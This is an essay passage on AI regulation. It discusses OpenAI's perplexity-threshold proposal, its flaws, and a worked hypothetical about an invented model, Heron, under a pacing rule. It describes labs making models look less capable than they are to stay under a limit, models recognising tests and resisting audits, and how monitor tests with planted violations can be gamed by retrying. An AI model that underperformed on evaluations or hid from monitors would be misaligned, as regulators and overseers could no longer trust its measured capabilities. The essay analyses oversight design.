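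The measure misses a good deal, as he acknowledges. Training a model to reason at length greatly improves its abilities but does not lower its perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although almost three years separate them. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed GPT-5.2, a far more capable model. Perplexity may be a reasonable measure of pretraining, but a rule based on it alone would push developers to improve their models in other ways.

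Comparing models from different labs is also difficult, because labs divide text into tokens differently. If Model A divides 100 bytes of text into 25 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.80 per token, its total is 20. If Model B divides the same text into 20 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.95 per token, its total is 19. Model B predicted the text better, despite its worse score per token. Dividing each total by the number of bytes solves this problem. Microsoft avoided it by using OpenAI's test data and way of dividing text. Its MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A wider scheme would need test data that no single company controls.

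Perplexity does not measure generality either. OpenAI measured its published scores on its internal code, so a model that had learned only to program might do well on them. Testing on varied texts would distinguish a programming specialist from a general model much better. AlphaFold has no perplexity score because it does not predict text. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a further objection from Google DeepMind researchers, who say a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

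A legal limit on perplexity would also change how companies treat the test. Labs normally want good scores, so evaluators worry that a model has seen the test data beforehand. Under a limit, a lab would want its model to seem less capable than it is. The lab could leave out training texts that resemble the test data and still build a model that is strong elsewhere. Regulators would need to keep the test data secret and use tests of ability as well. OpenAI does propose using perplexity alongside other evaluations.

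### Limits relative to people

Altman and Brockman's plan of 30 November combines capability thresholds with a limit on superintelligence relative to people. They would use perplexity to help set the thresholds. Models have become harder to monitor as they have improved, so OpenAI wants the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability.

Perplexity can't set the limit relative to people, because it only compares models with one another. OpenAI also says the limit could rise as human capabilities grow. If people count as more capable because they work with AI tools, each better model could justify a higher limit for the next one.

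The plan leaves other important details open. PYMNTS notes that Pachocki set no first limit or date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that his proposal does not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on educational technology, read OpenAI's November plan as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His reading is too harsh if labs later agree on a numerical limit, since a published scale makes it easier to choose one, but until they do, the plan does not prevent OpenAI from training anything.

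### One model under a pacing rule

Suppose Congress passes a rule that combines OpenAI's threshold with Amodei's institutions, and a company wants to train a general model called Heron. The model and all the figures are invented. The threshold is a log-perplexity of 0.70 on texts that a government agency keeps secret. To train past it, the company must show that its monitors catch at least 99 per cent of violations by checking Heron's reasoning and actions.

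The company estimates from smaller training runs that Heron will reach 0.68, so it files a risk assessment before training begins. The agency scores saved versions of the model during training and orders a halt at 0.70. A dishonest company could hide the training run or submit a weaker model in Heron's place. Evaluators inside the company and records of its computation would make this harder. An honest company could still stop at 0.71 and then make Heron much stronger by training it to reason, a gain the threshold would not capture.

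Next, testers check the safeguards by planting 300 violations in Heron's work, and the monitors have to catch every one. Monitors that catch only 99 per cent of violations would pass about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But if the company can run the test ten times, with new violations each time, and submit the best result, the same monitors have about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once. The rule should therefore require a real improvement to the monitors before each new attempt and count failed attempts.

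Even an honest pass applies only to violations like the planted ones. Pachocki himself expects models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range to be better at recognising tests and harder to audit. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that approving models one by one is bound to fail because nobody knows how to reliably predict a model's dangers. Common Dreams quotes their warning that companies might "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

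Somebody then has to decide whether Heron passes. At Anthropic today, its own Responsible Scaling Officer signs off on risk assessments. Amodei's law would have a government agency or a licensed firm run the tests. An agency can fail a model without losing a customer, but it may lack the staff to understand the evidence. A licensed firm may have the expertise, but it has a reason to be lenient if the developer chooses and pays it. There are also few firms to choose from. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* describes METR as having a "monopoly on trust".

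Suppose the monitors catch 294 of the 300 violations. The agency blocks Heron's release and any further training. Without other restrictions, the company could still use this powerful model internally, including for research on its successor. The rule therefore also has to limit how staff use Heron and require the company to protect its parameters from theft.

The company improves its monitors, passes a new test and finishes training Heron. It must then wait 75 days before using Heron to help build the next model. In the meantime, it continues that research with an older model and uses Heron for what it calls alignment work. Only someone with access to the company's internal records could tell whether this work also makes the next model more capable.

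The rule would not apply if the same company trained a narrow model of virus proteins, because that model has no perplexity score on text. This exemption would suit harmless narrow models and encourage companies to build them. But dangerous narrow models would need their own licences, based on the knowledge they contain and who may use them.

### Whether the rules protect incumbents

Some critics think such rules would benefit the leading companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, says that rules designed for labs with large legal teams would let incumbents write them and keep others out. He also complains, Freedom Bunker reports, that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but never how to align the officials who could shut it down. After Amodei's September essay, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that labs should police themselves without a cartel.

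Le Pogam has a point about cost, though how far it holds depends on where the rule begins to apply. A rule that covers only frontier training runs would not require a start-up that makes video tools to assess their risks. The burden would fall on a company trying to join the leaders, which would have to pay for evaluators and tests before it had much income. A waiting period partly has the opposite effect, because it holds back the leader more than a company that is behind, which can use the time to catch up.

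A different worry is that companies will support weak rules to prevent strong ones. *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) gives the example of facial recognition. In 2019, as campaigners called for bans on police use of the technology, several technology companies stopped resisting regulation and said they supported it. With Microsoft's support, Washington state eventually passed a law that made audits optional and did not ban police use. Brennan and colleagues feared that Amodei's calls for AI regulation would similarly lead to a federal law that required little more than disclosure and prevented states from going further.

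Amodei answers that fear in his November essay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as saying that a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and promises to make passing such laws one of his top priorities.

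Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group, agrees with many of the proposals but does not believe Anthropic will fight for them. He says the company has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams, that draft would have overridden certain state AI laws and kept the government from blocking a dangerous model unless the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophic harm. Supporting that draft is hard to reconcile with Amodei's floor or his call for a government that can halt training. Bullock suggests that somebody write the strong bill the essay describes, so that Anthropic has to say publicly whether it supports it.
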